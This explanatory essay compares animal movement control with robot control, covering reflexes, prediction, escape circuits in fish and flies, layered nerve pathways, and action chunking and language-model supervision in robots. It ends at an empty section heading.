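Much of the rhythm of walking, swimming and flying comes from *central pattern generators*, which are nerve circuits that produce regular bursts of activity without rhythmic input. They sit in the spinal cord of vertebrates and in the equivalent nerve cord of insects. *The neuromechanics of animal locomotion* (Ramdya and Ijspeert, 2023) describes the same basic arrangement in both groups, although a mouse's cord has about a million neurons and a fly's about ten thousand. Relatively few neurons from the brain start the rhythm, and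 signals from the limbs adjust it. Reflexes can also produce a rhythm on their own when each movement triggers the next, and simulations suggest that crawling worms and walking people may rely partly on such chains.

Animals also prepare for single events. When people or monkeys drop through a false floor, their muscles activate in time to land on the false floor, not the real one below. Human runners who see a step down change their leg stiffness before they reach it but not while they are on it. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues give the example of people who keep their balance by activating particular muscles just before a push they can predict.

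These preparations fail when the expectation is wrong. In four of the hidden drops, a guinea fowl took a second step before leaving the pit and typically placed that foot as if the floor were still at the height of the paper. Froghoppers, small insects that jump by releasing stored elastic energy, can fail if a foot slips during the release, because the movement is too fast to correct. Cuban tree frogs have a related problem on a springy perch, where their legs begin to extend before they have stored all the energy for the jump, though the slower take-off lets them recover more energy from the perch. On slippery ground, an animal can lower the risk in advance by turning more slowly and less sharply, as *Faster fowl fall frequently* (2026) proposes for guinea fowl.

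Animals may also have too little time to prepare when they move fast. On a treadmill with obstacles, guinea fowl moving at 0.7 metres per second increased their calf muscle activity in the steps before an obstacle, especially when it was easy to see. At 1.3 metres per second, the increase came mainly after the foot had touched it, even when the obstacle was easy to see.

Over longer periods, animals can revise their preset commands. *Tuning of feedforward control enables stable muscle force-length dynamics* describes guinea fowl whose calf muscles had lost their stretch reflex after nerve damage and regrowth. These birds activated the muscle about 23 ms earlier in each stride than intact birds. Earlier activation plausibly gives the muscle time to stiffen before the foot bears weight, which makes up for some of the missing feedback.

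### Predicting from copies of commands

In the earlier example of a leg 10 degrees off target, the late controller with a gain of 1 overshot because it corrected the same error twice. A controller that records its own commands can avoid this. It subtracts the 10-degree correction it has already commanded from the 10-degree error in the late reading, estimates that the present error is zero, and makes no further correction.

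To make this calculation, an animal needs an *efference copy*, a copy of the command sent to the muscles, and an *internal model*, which predicts how that command will change the animal's body and the signals from its senses. Recordings from fruit flies show something similar. When a fly turns of its own accord, the neurons that detect visual rotation receive a signal that cancels the expected visual motion. They do not receive this signal when the fly turns in response to an outside disturbance.

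*A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies* (Campbell, Lin and Krapp, 2025) analyses a controller based on these findings. One part sends the complete command for an intended movement straight to the muscles. An internal model predicts the sensory input, and a feedback controller responds only to the difference between the predicted and actual input.

Let r be the intended position and x the actual one. Let C be the part that turns an intention into a command, P the body's response to commands, H the senses with their delay, F the prediction and B the feedback controller. Each letter stands for a process that unfolds in time, but a standard method, the Laplace transform, allows engineers to multiply them like numbers:

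x = P × [C × r + B × (F × r − H × x)]

If the prediction is accurate, then F = H × P × C, and the equation simplifies to

x = P × C × r

H has dropped out, so slow senses no longer affect the intended movement. But if an outside disturbance would move the body by d on its own, it adds this term to x:

d ÷ (1 + P × B × H)

H is still there, so the delay limits the response to a disturbance just as it does without the efference copy.

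Campbell and colleagues also simulated intended movements with 36 combinations of body dynamics and sensor delay. They compared their design with plain feedback and with a Smith predictor, allowing their design about the same peak effort as plain feedback. These are the average times for the movement to settle within 2% of its target:

| Controller | No sensor delay | 50 ms delay | 100 ms delay |
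|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feedback | 0.79 s | 1.00 s | 1.18 s |
| Smith predictor | about 0.84 s | about 0.84 s | about 0.84 s |
| Efference-copy design | about 0.20 s | about 0.20 s | about 0.20 s |

The analysis helps explain how top table tennis players can complete a forehand stroke in under 200 ms when visual feedback takes about 160 ms to affect the arm. It also suggests that the efference copy helps a fly's visual neurons respond to an unexpected gust during a turn. The copy cancels the motion the fly expects, which keeps the neurons away from the top of their range, where they would respond less.

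An inaccurate model causes errors. In one simulation, the body suddenly responded 20% less strongly to commands than the model assumed. The efference-copy design kept a small, lasting error because its sensors, like many in animals, responded mainly to changes and soon stopped registering the mismatch. The other two designs corrected the error fully. When the sensors changed instead of the body, the efference-copy design ended up closer to its target than the others. This is a mathematical study, so it shows what an animal could gain from such a design but not how much real animals gain.

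### Learning to stand with a longer delay

If people rely on internal models to balance, a sudden change in the delay between their actions and the results should make them unsteady until the models adjust. Rasman and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to stand with unexpected sensorimotor delays*, tested this with a robotic platform that moves a standing person as if the body were an upside-down pendulum. The platform measures the turning force at the person's ankles and moves the body accordingly. It can also add a set delay before each movement.

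Young adults normally balance with a delay of about 100 to 160 ms. Rasman and colleagues found that, with training, people can learn to stand with as much as 400 ms of added delay. In a follow-up study, *Learning to stand with sensorimotor delays generalizes across directions*, people at first could not stand for more than a few seconds with 350 ms of added delay.

The total delay is then 500 to 560 ms, which appears too long for simple feedback. Kovacs and colleagues' formula for balancing sticks, ¾ × g × T², gives a minimum length of 1.8 to 2.3 m for a stick that delayed proportional-derivative control can keep upright. A person who sways only at the ankles is roughly a uniform stick, and most people are shorter than this minimum. This rough calculation suggests that the trained participants used prediction, although it does not rule out some other kind of control.

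The follow-up study's first experiment trained 24 people with the delay either front to back or side to side, while the platform held them still in the other direction. What they learned carried over to the untrained direction. Learning also transferred from balancing the platform by hand to balancing it with the legs. These results fit better with people having learned something general about the delay than with their having only memorised a set of ankle movements.

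Relearning takes practice, and *Age-related impairments and influence of visual feedback when learning to stand* reports that older adults learn less well than young adults with an added delay of 250 ms. Their natural delays are also 10 to 30 ms longer.

### Robots with springy legs and preset rhythms

Engineers have used springy legs and preset rhythms to build robots that need little feedback. RHex is a six-legged robot with curved, springy legs that rotate like wheels. A simple clock drives the legs in two sets of three. Ramdya and Ijspeert explain that the robot can run stably without sensing the ground if its legs have the right stiffness. Its designers drew on studies of cockroaches whose muscle activity hardly differed between flat and very rough ground. RHex has crossed mud, sand and dense vegetation, so preset commands and suitable mechanics can be enough for difficult terrain, although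 the designers had to find the right stiffness themselves.

A newer robot, Morti, learns to use its springs. Felix Ruppert and Alexander Badri-Spröwitz at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems built this four-legged robot with flexible joints and two feedback loops, which adapt its control over short and long periods. Morti learned to walk with reasonable energy efficiency after about an hour of trial and error in the laboratory. In *Bio-robots step towards brain-body co-adaptation*, Valero-Cuevas and Erwin compare Morti to a newborn foal and cite simulation evidence that elastic tendons can make learning easier.

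The robot Morti quickly learned to work with its springy body, although the springs had to be in place before the learning began. An hour of walking in a laboratory is much weaker evidence of how it would cope with a hidden drop or a hard shove.

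## Escape reflexes and the situations in which they fail

Springs, preset movements and prediction help an animal recover from being pushed or stepping into a hole. But an animal under attack has to start a new movement within milliseconds, and a wrong turn can kill it. Escape reflexes are among the fastest reactions known, so they are a good test of whether fast reactions are also robust.

### How a fish turns away from danger

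When a sudden sound or surge of water reaches a fish, the fish bends into a C shape, away from the source, and then swims off with a sweep of its tail. Biologists call this a C-start. It usually begins with one of the two *Mauthner cells*, giant nerve cells on either side of the hindbrain, the part of the brain next to the spinal cord. If the disturbance comes from the left, the signal takes this route:

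1. Hair cells in the left ear detect the disturbance and excite the nerve that runs from the ear to the brain.
2. The nerve excites the left Mauthner cell. Part of the connection is electrical, so some current passes straight into the cell without waiting for a chemical messenger.
3. When the cell's voltage has risen from about −79 to −61 millivolts, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse.
4. The spike travels along a thick fibre that crosses to the right side of the body and runs the length of the spinal cord, where it excites the neurons that control the trunk muscles.
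5. The muscles on the right contract, and the fish bends to the right.

There are only three synapses between the fish's hair cells and the neurons that control its muscles. *Evolution of brains and behavior for optimal foraging* (Catania, 2012) reports that the fish begins to turn about 7 ms after it detects the disturbance and is fully bent by 25 ms. The stretch reflex of a 20 kg dog has fewer synapses but takes 23 ms to produce its first force, largely because its signals have much further to travel.

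One spike in a Mauthner cell is enough to commit the fish to a turn. The spike activates muscles all along one side of the body, while inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, suppress the muscles on the opposite side so that the two sides don't pull against each other. The first Mauthner cell to fire determines which way the fish turns.

A loud sound reaches both ears, so a fish needs a way to stop the Mauthner cell on the quieter side from firing. Koyama, Minale and colleagues (2016), in *A circuit motif in the zebrafish hindbrain*, recorded from both Mauthner cells and one inhibitory neuron at a time in zebrafish larvae. Each ear excites the inhibitory neurons on its own side. Each of these neurons suppresses both Mauthner cells, but it suppresses the one on the opposite side about 2.4 times as strongly, which favours a turn away from the louder side.

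In a computer model, that arrangement failed when strong sounds reached both ears, because the inhibition silenced both Mauthner cells and no escape followed. The model worked once the inhibitory neurons on the two sides also suppressed each other. Nobody had reported such connections, so the researchers looked for them in real larvae and found them in 14 of 17 pairs of neurons. The model also suggests that this inhibition slightly delays the Mauthner cell's firing, but removing it on one side makes the fish more likely to turn the wrong way.

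The spike does not necessarily determine how far the fish turns. In *Fast-starting after a breath*, Domenici, Norin and colleagues (2014) dropped a rubber cone into the water near 38 catfish, whose first bends ranged from 11 to 194 degrees. They filmed the fish but did not record from their neurons, so they could not tell whether slower circuits caused some of the variation.

### A slower escape that uses more information

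Biologists have generally thought that giant neurons make escapes faster but less flexible, according to the review *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance*. Zebrafish larvae also have a second kind of escape, which is slower but more flexible. Marquart, Tabor and colleagues (2019), in *Prepontine non-giant neurons drive flexible escape behavior in zebrafish*, filmed larvae at 1,000 frames per second while a device shook their dish. The same larva could respond to equally strong shakes with a fast escape on one trial and a delayed one on another.

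| | Fast escape | Delayed escape |
|---|---|---|
| Turn begins | Within 12 ms | After 16 to 50 ms |
| Neurons that start it | A Mauthner cell | About 20 smaller neurons on each side of the hindbrain |
| Movement | Strong and much the same each time | Weaker and more variable |
| Effect of a spot of light | None detected | Larvae tend to turn towards it |

To find the neurons behind the delayed escape, the researchers used 28 strains of fish. In each strain, a drug killed a different set of neurons. Three strains lost more than half of their delayed escapes but none of their fast ones, and the neurons they had lost overlapped in only one small area. Destroying the neurons in that area on both sides of the brain with a laser eliminated delayed escapes. When the neurons were destroyed on only one side, more than 80% of delayed escapes went towards the intact side.

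The two-sided operation also made fast escapes less common, perhaps because the laser damaged nearby tissue. But a separate experiment by Marquart and colleagues supports the cluster's role. They gave its neurons a light-sensitive protein and switched them on with light. Lighting one side made the larvae move in about 55% of trials, and half of those movements began with a large bend like a C-start, usually towards the lit side.

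The delayed escape takes a longer route through the brain, which gives other information time to affect it. Zebrafish larvae are attracted to light, so the researchers placed a spot of light to one side before shaking the dish. The larvae tended to turn towards the light only in delayed escapes, and mutant larvae with no connections from eye to brain did not have this tendency. This shows that vision can steer a delayed escape, but not that the delay exists for that purpose.

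Fruit flies also have two ways of escaping. In a long take-off, the fly raises its wings before it jumps, which gives it a stable start. In a short take-off, it jumps with its wings tucked against its body and has less control in the air. A single spike in the *giant fibres*, a pair of thick neurons running from the brain to the fly's nerve cord, triggers the short version. As in fish, the same stimulus can produce either response. According to *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*, the short take-off is more common when an object approaches quickly. The giant fibres also fire during long take-offs, but later.

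Chai, Morrow and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter-duration escapes driven by Drosophila giant interneurons promote survival during predation*, tested whether the giant fibres help flies survive predators. They silenced the fibres genetically in 100 flies and put them in a box with 100 normal flies and 10 wild damselflies, which hunt flies. After eight hours, the damselflies had eaten more of the silenced flies, and the result held across repeated trials. In separate videos of 31 attacks, silenced flies escaped about half as often as normal ones. Normal flies escaped all the slower attacks but not all the faster ones.

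The advantage came from taking off sooner, not from noticing the predator sooner. When the researchers showed flies a simulated approaching object, normal flies and flies with silenced giant fibres began to raise their wings at about the same time. If the object approached quickly, however, the normal flies left the ground sooner. Chai and colleagues note that in crayfish and zebrafish, by contrast, giant neurons make the first movement earlier.

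### Why animals sometimes do not respond

Even a healthy animal may not respond to an apparent attack. In *Neural circuits underlying habituation of visually evoked escape behaviors in larval zebrafish*, Fotowat, Engert and Kawakami (2023) held the heads of zebrafish larvae in gel, left their tails free, and showed them a *looming stimulus*, a dark disc that grows like an approaching predator. On the first showing, the larvae flicked their tails about 60% of the time, and 76% of those flicks would have taken them away from the disc.

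The researchers next selected larvae that had responded to the first disc and showed it to one eye ten times. The larvae responded less and less, and the decline was faster when the showings were 10 seconds apart than when they were 180 seconds apart. This weakening of the response to a repeated stimulus is called *habituation*. Most of the response returned when the researchers showed the disc to the other eye, so tired muscles cannot explain the decline.

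A growing dark disc also dims the whole scene. Dimming alone did not make the larvae flee, but after five rounds of dimming they ignored the disc. Other larvae first saw ten expanding checkerboards, which do not dim the scene. They stopped responding to the checkerboards but still responded strongly to the disc. A few harmless changes in light were enough to stop the larvae from responding to something that looked like an attack, which seems to fit the definition of brittleness.

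It might also be sensible. Fleeing uses energy and interrupts feeding, so an animal that fled from every shadow would do badly. In a simple version of this trade-off, an animal should flee when

chance that the threat is real × loss avoided by fleeing > cost of fleeing

If fleeing from a real attack prevents 1,000 times as much harm as a needless escape causes, fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 1 in 1,000. Each harmless shadow lowers the animal's estimate of that chance. A hungry animal also loses more by leaving food, and *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* (Evans, Stempel and colleagues, 2019) reports that hungry crayfish flee less often from something sweeping overhead. The review also describes the opposite of habituation, in which many animals become more likely to flee, and flee more vigorously, after a predator repeatedly approaches them.

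This reasoning explains the decline better than it explains why some larvae did not respond the first time. A larva that has never seen the disc has no evidence that it is harmless, yet about 40% of first showings produced no tail flick. Some of these larvae may have frozen, which is also a defence, but the researchers did not count freezing as an escape. Others may have failed to respond because of random variation in their nerves. An experiment without a predator or food does not measure what the animal gains or loses by staying still, so it cannot show whether a missed response is an error or a useful saving of effort.

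The 60% figure is also weak evidence about free-swimming fish. Fotowat and colleagues observed that tethered larvae habituate faster than free ones. Marquart and colleagues found that larvae with their heads held in place made delayed escapes in only 1.1% of trials, too few to repeat the light-spot test with brain imaging.

### A snake that makes fish turn towards it

An animal may save effort by not responding to a threat, but an escape response that takes it into a predator's mouth is clearly a failure. The tentacled snake, a water snake from Southeast Asia that eats only fish, triggers this failure in its prey. It lies still with its neck bent into a J until a fish swims between its head and its body. Just before striking, it twitches its body on the far side of the fish. The twitch sends a pressure wave through the water, and the fish turns away from the wave and towards the snake's jaws.

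The snake's head takes about 25 ms to reach the fish, so a C-start that begins after 7 ms is well under way when the jaws arrive. Akst (2009), in *Snakes trick prey for easy meal*, describes Catania's original experiments, in which fish fled towards the snake's head 78% of the time. The snakes caught 65% of the fish that turned towards their heads and 50% of those that turned away, towards the twitch. Turning towards the twitch improved the fish's chances, though it would be a mistake with most predators.

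If the fish is at a right angle to the jaws, a C-start carries it sideways instead of towards the snake. The snake then strikes where the fish's head will probably be. In *Born Knowing*, Catania (2010) tested whether snakes have to learn this, using ten newborns that had never met a live fish. A thin plastic sheet let the pressure wave through but kept the snakes from touching the fish. In 100 trials, the fish made 88 C-starts, 74 of them away from the twitch. The snakes aimed an average of 5.3 mm to the far side of the fish's starting position, so they did not need experience to make the prediction.

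The snake's strike can also fail, because it is a feedforward movement, too fast for the snake to correct by sight. When Catania replaced the plastic with glass, the pressure wave no longer reached the fish and they did not turn, but two snakes still aimed about 6 mm to the side. The strike relies on an expectation about the fish, much as the fish's reaction relies on one about where predators come from.

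### Birds that flush insects

The painted redstart, a small North American songbird, spreads and swings its boldly patterned wings and tail until insects take off, then catches them in the air. *Exploitation of an ancient escape circuit by an avian predator* (2000) describes using model birds to test this display on flies. The models worked best when they had contrasting patterns and stood out against the background, and movement also helped.

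Flies' giant fibres seem to be part of the reason. In a second paper, *Exploitation of an ancient escape circuit by an avian predator*, Jabłoński and Strausfeld (2001) compared different kinds of flies and found that those with thicker, shorter giant fibres took off when the threat was further away. The wiring that helps a fruit fly escape a damselfly may therefore make other flies reveal themselves to a redstart sooner. This is only a correlation, though, and the flies may differ in other ways, such as their eyesight.

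The redstart's display may also steer the insects. In Jablonski's *Sensory exploitation of prey* (2001), flies fled from a model bird's raised tail towards the area in front of its forehead, where a real bird could probably see them with both eyes. In the wild, 80% of redstarts' chases went in a direction consistent with this.

Both the snake and the redstart are examples of what Richard Dawkins called the *rare enemy effect*, in which an uncommon predator exploits a response that works well against common ones. Turning towards the snake's head raised a fish's chance of capture by 15 percentage points. If turning away from a disturbance lowers the risk from ordinary predators by 30 points (an illustrative figure), the reflex is worth having unless snakes make more than two-thirds of all attacks. Catania does not expect fish to evolve a defence against the snake, because he presumes they rarely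 meet one.

### Worm-grunting, windows and evolutionary traps

People can be rare enemies too. In a technique known as worm-grunting, bait collectors in Florida drive a wooden stake into the ground and rub it with a piece of iron. The vibrations bring hundreds of earthworms to the surface. Charles Darwin passed on the idea that worms mistake such vibrations for a mole. *Behavioral pieces of neuroethological puzzles* (Catania, 2017) describes how Catania tested this idea.

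When he put a mole into soil containing worms, many of them fled to the surface, and recordings of digging moles had the same effect. The vibrations from moles and worm-grunters also overlapped in frequency. Rain was a poor explanation for the worms surfacing, because in one set of tests only 3 of 250 worms emerged from soil soaked by simulated rain, and they took more than 15 minutes.

Moles don't chase worms above ground, so surfacing is a good way to escape them. But surfacing is risky even when no collector is waiting. Worms took more than half an hour on average to burrow back into the soil, and some died in the heat or were eaten by ants, beetles and lizards.

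Biologists call it an *evolutionary trap* when a once-useful response harms an animal because its surroundings have changed, often through human activity. Birds flying into windows are an example. In a forest, a bird that can see sky or branches usually has open air between itself and them. Clear glass lets the bird see the same things but blocks its path, and reflective glass shows it trees that are behind it.

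An earthworm promptly flees the vibrations of a stake in the soil because they resemble those of a digging mole, while a bird may have no warning of a window until it hits the glass. Faster nerves would help neither animal. The worm needs some way to tell a stake from a mole, and the bird needs a visible sign of the barrier, such as closely spaced markings on the pane.

### Which conditions animal reactions cover

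Escape reflexes support a limited version of the premise that animals react robustly. Animals respond quickly, and usually well, to the kinds of threat their ancestors often met, but even these responses sometimes fail. In the trials with newborn snakes, 12 of 100 twitches produced no C-start, and 14 of the 88 C-starts went towards the disturbance.

Protection can also vary with the direction of the threat. Young, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) found in *Hoverfly responses to looming stimuli depend on elevation and speed* that the neurons carrying looming signals from a hoverfly's brain to its movement centres respond mainly to objects in the lower part of its view. A test that used only threats from below could therefore overstate how well these neurons respond to threats from other directions.

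Comparisons between animals and robots should also distinguish ordinary failures from those an adversary causes. A robot that falls on wet leaves has failed at something dogs deal with routinely. If a robot falls because a researcher searched for the exact input that would make its policy fail, the fairer comparison is with a minnow beside a tentacled snake, which exploits the minnow's escape reflex.

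## Combining fast simple control with slow flexible control

A zebrafish larva has a fast escape response that a spot of light doesn't affect and a delayed one that vision can steer. Vertebrates divide much of their control of movement in a similar way. In *layered control*, fast, crude control loops run below slower, more accurate ones, and several layers can act on the body at once.

Wilson and Prescott (2022), in *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure*, explain that layered control doesn't require commands to flow only from top to bottom, as they do in a strict hierarchy. They add that lower layers can work without the higher ones, either early in development or after brain damage. Cats whose spinal cords have been cut, for example, still lift a paw over an obstacle.

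### Why fast nerves carry less detail

A nerve is a bundle of fibres called axons. Thick axons carry signals faster than thin ones, but four axons of half the diameter fit in the space of one. A nerve of a given size can therefore hold a few fast axons or many slow ones, and many axons can carry more detail. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, compare two human nerves that help keep the eyes on target:

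| | Nerve from the balance organs | Optic nerve |
|---|---|---|
| Number of axons | 20,000 | About 1 million |
| Average diameter | 3 micrometres | 0.6 micrometres |
| Total cross-section of the axons | 0.14 mm² | 0.28 mm² |
| Delay before the eyes respond | About 10 ms | About 100 ms |

The cross-sections follow from the first two rows. The optic nerve has 50 times as many axons in only twice the area. The delay is longer partly because these axons are thin and partly because visual signals pass through several areas of the cortex before they reach the eye muscles.

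The two loops explain why a hand looks blurred when it shakes but stays mostly clear when the head shakes instead. The hand begins to blur at one or two shakes per second, when vision can no longer keep up. The balance reflex compensates for head movements up to about 20 per second.

### A model of a mountain biker

Nakahira and colleagues wanted to know how much an animal gains by mixing fast, coarse pathways with slow, fine ones. They modelled a mountain biker who has to stay on a winding, bumpy trail. At each time step, the rider's distance from the middle of the trail changes as follows:

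new error = old error + disturbance + correction

The disturbance is a bump or a bend, and the correction arrives through nerves that have a delay of T steps and carry R bits of information per step. If no disturbance is larger than 1, the best possible controller has a worst-case error of

T + 1 ÷ (2^R − 1)

The first term is the effect of delay. For T steps nothing corrects the disturbances, so they can add up to T.

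The second term is the error caused by coarse signals. Suppose the error always stays within E on either side of the trail. A new disturbance can push it out to E + 1. With R bits, the controller can tell which of 2^R equal parts of that range contains the error and correct for the middle of that part, which leaves an error of at most (E + 1) ÷ 2^R. Setting this limit equal to E gives E = 1 ÷ (2^R − 1). The error is therefore at most 1 with one bit per step and about 0.14 with three.

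For a nerve of fixed size, the model assumes that R = λ × nerve delay, where λ stands for the space and energy available. A nerve that carries more detail (a higher R) is therefore always slower. The extra delay matters only if the rider is short of time. A rider feels a bump after the wheel has hit it, so every step of delay adds to the error. The rider can see a bend in advance, so a slow nerve does no harm as long as its delay is shorter than the warning.

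The example in the table uses two of the paper's settings, λ = 0.1 and 10 further steps of reflex delay that no choice of nerve can remove. It also assumes that bumps and bends are equally large and the rider sees bends 20 steps ahead. Figures are rounded.

| Nerves in the two loops | Error from bumps | Error from bends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fast (3.8 steps) | 17.1 | 3.3 | 20.4 |
| Both slow (20 steps) | 30.3 | 0.3 | 30.7 |
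| Both at the best compromise (5.3 steps) | 17.6 | 2.2 | 19.8 |
| Fast reflex, slow planning | 17.1 | 0.3 | 17.5 |

The mixture has the lowest error, but it is only 12% below that of the best compromise because most of the error comes from the fixed delay of 10 steps. If the bumps are a tenth as large as the bends, the calculated advantage is 33%.

Nakahira and colleagues call this kind of gain a "diversity-enabled sweet spot". *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) gives another example, virtual memory in computers, where a small, fast memory and a large, slow disk together behave almost like a single large, fast memory.

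### What the steering experiments tested

The formula adds the errors from bumps and bends, which assumes that the two loops do not interfere with each other. To test this, Nakahira and colleagues had people use a gaming steering wheel to follow a trail on a screen. A motor jerked the wheel to imitate bumps. People steered with bumps only, with bends only, and with both.

The error with both was similar to the sum of the other two errors, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the correlation over time was 0.57, so the sum accounted for only about a third of the variation. The two loops seem to be roughly independent in this task, but the evidence is not strong.

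A second experiment, with four people, tested the two terms of the formula. The researchers delayed the display, made the steering respond in coarse steps, or did both. After allowing for the error people make anyway, they found that the combined effect of delay and coarseness was roughly the sum of their separate effects, as the formula predicts.

The model predicts that a mixture of nerves has an advantage over a uniform set, but neither experiment compared the two, which would be difficult in a living person. The prediction fits the anatomy of the eye's two nerves, though the researchers already knew that anatomy when they built the model.

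### The layers of a vertebrate

Typical delays range from nothing to more than a tenth of a second:

| Layer | Example | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle and tendon | A preflex resists a stretch | None |
| Spinal cord | Stretch reflex of a 20 kg dog | 23 ms |
| Brainstem | Balance reflex steadies a person's eyes | About 10 ms |
| Cortex, for eye movements | A person's eyes follow a moving object | About 100 ms |
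| Cortex, for arm movements | Vision corrects a person's arm | About 160 ms |

The figures come from different species and methods, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The brainstem is higher than the spinal cord but can respond sooner, partly because its signals travel only a few centimetres to reach the eyes.

The higher layers also adjust the lower ones. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, tunes the strength of the eye reflex as a child's head grows or when a person gets new glasses. Other circuits stiffen the muscles before an expected bump.

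Merel, Botvinick and Wayne (2019), in *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines*, find the same design principles in animals and in successful artificial controllers. One is to give each layer of control only the information it needs. A circuit that moves the legs needs the positions of the joints but not the animal's reason for walking, so it can work unchanged whatever the animal's goal. Another is to turn frequent movements into quick routines, so that the slow layer doesn't have to work them out again.

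Merel and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid built this way. First, they used reinforcement learning to train many small networks, each to copy one short recording of a person moving. They then trained a larger network to reproduce all of these movements, using a short list of numbers to select and blend them. Finally, they trained a high-level network, which received camera images and the task, to control the body by choosing those numbers. Choosing the numbers at random produced human-like movements instead of twitching joints, so the high-level network could learn tasks that would otherwise have been very difficult.

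### Why large robot models act in chunks

A vision-language-action model is slow because each answer requires calculations with billions of stored numbers. According to *DiscreteRTC* (2026), a speed-optimised version of the 7-billion-parameter model OpenVLA still took 321 ms per answer on a powerful data-centre chip. Robots typically need a new command every 20 to 50 ms.

Engineers get around this with *action chunking*, in which the model outputs a whole sequence of future actions at once. In the simplest version, the robot takes a picture, waits for the model, carries out part of the chunk, and takes another picture. It stands still or repeats its last action while it waits, and it doesn't use new camera images while it carries out the chunk. Chunking is therefore a form of feedforward control, corrected only when the next chunk begins.

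Suppose a model takes 321 ms to produce a chunk of 50 actions, each lasting 20 ms, and the robot carries out 25 of them before it takes another picture. If the robot is reaching for a ball that rolls at 0.5 metres per second, the ball is already 16 cm from where the picture showed it when the reach begins, and 41 cm from that position after 25 actions.

The model might account for the ball's motion if it rolls steadily and the model has more than one picture to work from. But if the ball hits a chair leg just after the robot takes a picture, the robot spends 321 ms computing, 500 ms carrying out actions that are now wrong, and another 321 ms computing from a new picture, so it takes 1.14 seconds to begin responding to the bounce.

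Taking pictures more often has limited benefit. If the robot carried out only 5 actions at a time, it would respond within 0.74 seconds but stand still for 76% of the time instead of 39%.

### Computing the next chunk while the robot moves

The pauses disappear if the model computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, but the two chunks may not join smoothly. One might take the hand to the left of a bottle and the next to the right, so switching between them would make the arm jerk. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that such jumps also happen when the robot stops to compute, but that computing in the background makes them worse.

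*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) presents a method called real-time chunking:

1. From recent delays, a program estimates how many actions the robot will carry out before the next chunk is ready.
2. It fixes those actions at their values in the current chunk.
3. The model fills in the rest of the new chunk so that it follows on smoothly, much as photo software fills in a missing part of a picture.
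4. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

The method suits models that start with random numbers and refine them into actions over several rounds. In each round, an extra calculation pulls the beginning of the new chunk towards the fixed actions. *DiscreteRTC* applies the idea to models that start with a row of blanks and fill in a few at a time. In these models, the fixed actions can be filled in from the start.

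In the example with the ball, the model would start a new chunk every 17 actions, or 0.34 seconds. If the ball bounced just after one picture was taken, the bounce would appear in the next picture, 0.34 seconds later, and change the movement after another 0.34 seconds. Real-time chunking removes the pauses and shortens the longest wait from 1.14 to 0.68 seconds, but it cannot shorten the wait below the time the model needs for one answer.

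### A large slow model above a small fast one

The other remedy is to let a smaller network handle the quick corrections. *Your robot can't be smart, fast, and free. Evolution solved that already*, an article on the technology site The Next Web, describes Helix, the system that runs Figure AI's humanoid robots. A model with about 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instructions 7 to 9 times a second, and a network with 80 million parameters turns the result into movement 200 times a second.

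If the small network gets its own camera images at 30 per second, it could begin to respond to the bouncing ball in about 0.04 seconds. The table does not include camera and motor delays.

| Arrangement | Longest wait after a bounce | Distance the ball rolls |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stops to compute | 1.14 s | 57 cm |
| Model computes while the robot moves | 0.68 s | 34 cm |
| Small fast network follows the ball | About 0.04 s | 2 cm |

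These waits are calculated. A quick response is also useful only if it is right. A small network may follow a ball well and still fail to recognise that the ball is now rolling towards a glass. Measurements show a similar trade-off when a small model simply replaces a large one. In tests on real robot data cited by The Next Web, a 2-billion-parameter model more than halved the delay, to under a second, but was less accurate.

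Adding a slow layer can even make a robot perform worse. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated robot arm for kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models chose each arm movement, the best finished only 5.5% of tasks. They did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model already trained to move the arm.

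But the supervised arm did worse than the vision-language-action model alone. Early language models interfered so much that they ruined most of that model's performance, while the arm did nearly as well as the model alone when the best ones supervised it. The strongest supervisors did help on tasks the vision-language-action model could not do alone. A slow layer therefore seems most useful when it takes over only what the fast layer cannot handle.

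### Language models in control of a humanoid

In November 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested how well language models could control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

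| Model | Successful episodes out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra played a melody on a toy piano, added a number on an abacus, and fitted a part onto a cart successfully in every attempt. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But the models got only five dishes in total into the rack in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

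Artificial Analysis calls this direct control, but the language models almost certainly did not balance the robot joint by joint. Berman and colleagues estimate that doing so in real time would take about 83 commands a second. The models they tested in July could produce one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, a few hundred times too slow. Their tests paused simulated time while a model generated each command, but even then a minute of walking would require about 5,000 commands.

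A faster program must therefore have kept the robot upright between the language model's decisions. The models could have written this program themselves, since they worked by writing and running code, but it was more likely a ready-made walking controller, because every model made the robot walk every time. Four months earlier, none of the models that Berman and colleagues tested could make the same type of robot stand up without a pretrained policy.

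In *End-to-End Language-Action Model for Humanoid Whole Body Control* (2026), a policy on the real G1 chooses target angles for the joints 50 times a second. In the layer below, a proportional-derivative controller sets the motor torques 200 times a second. Because the controller's readings are only a few milliseconds old, each joint behaves like a spring with a damper.

The 61 successes are thus mainly evidence about the slow layer, which interprets the scene, plans the task and guides the hands. They are weak evidence about fast reactions, because none of the ten tasks was to recover from a shove or a slip.

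### How far the likeness to animals goes

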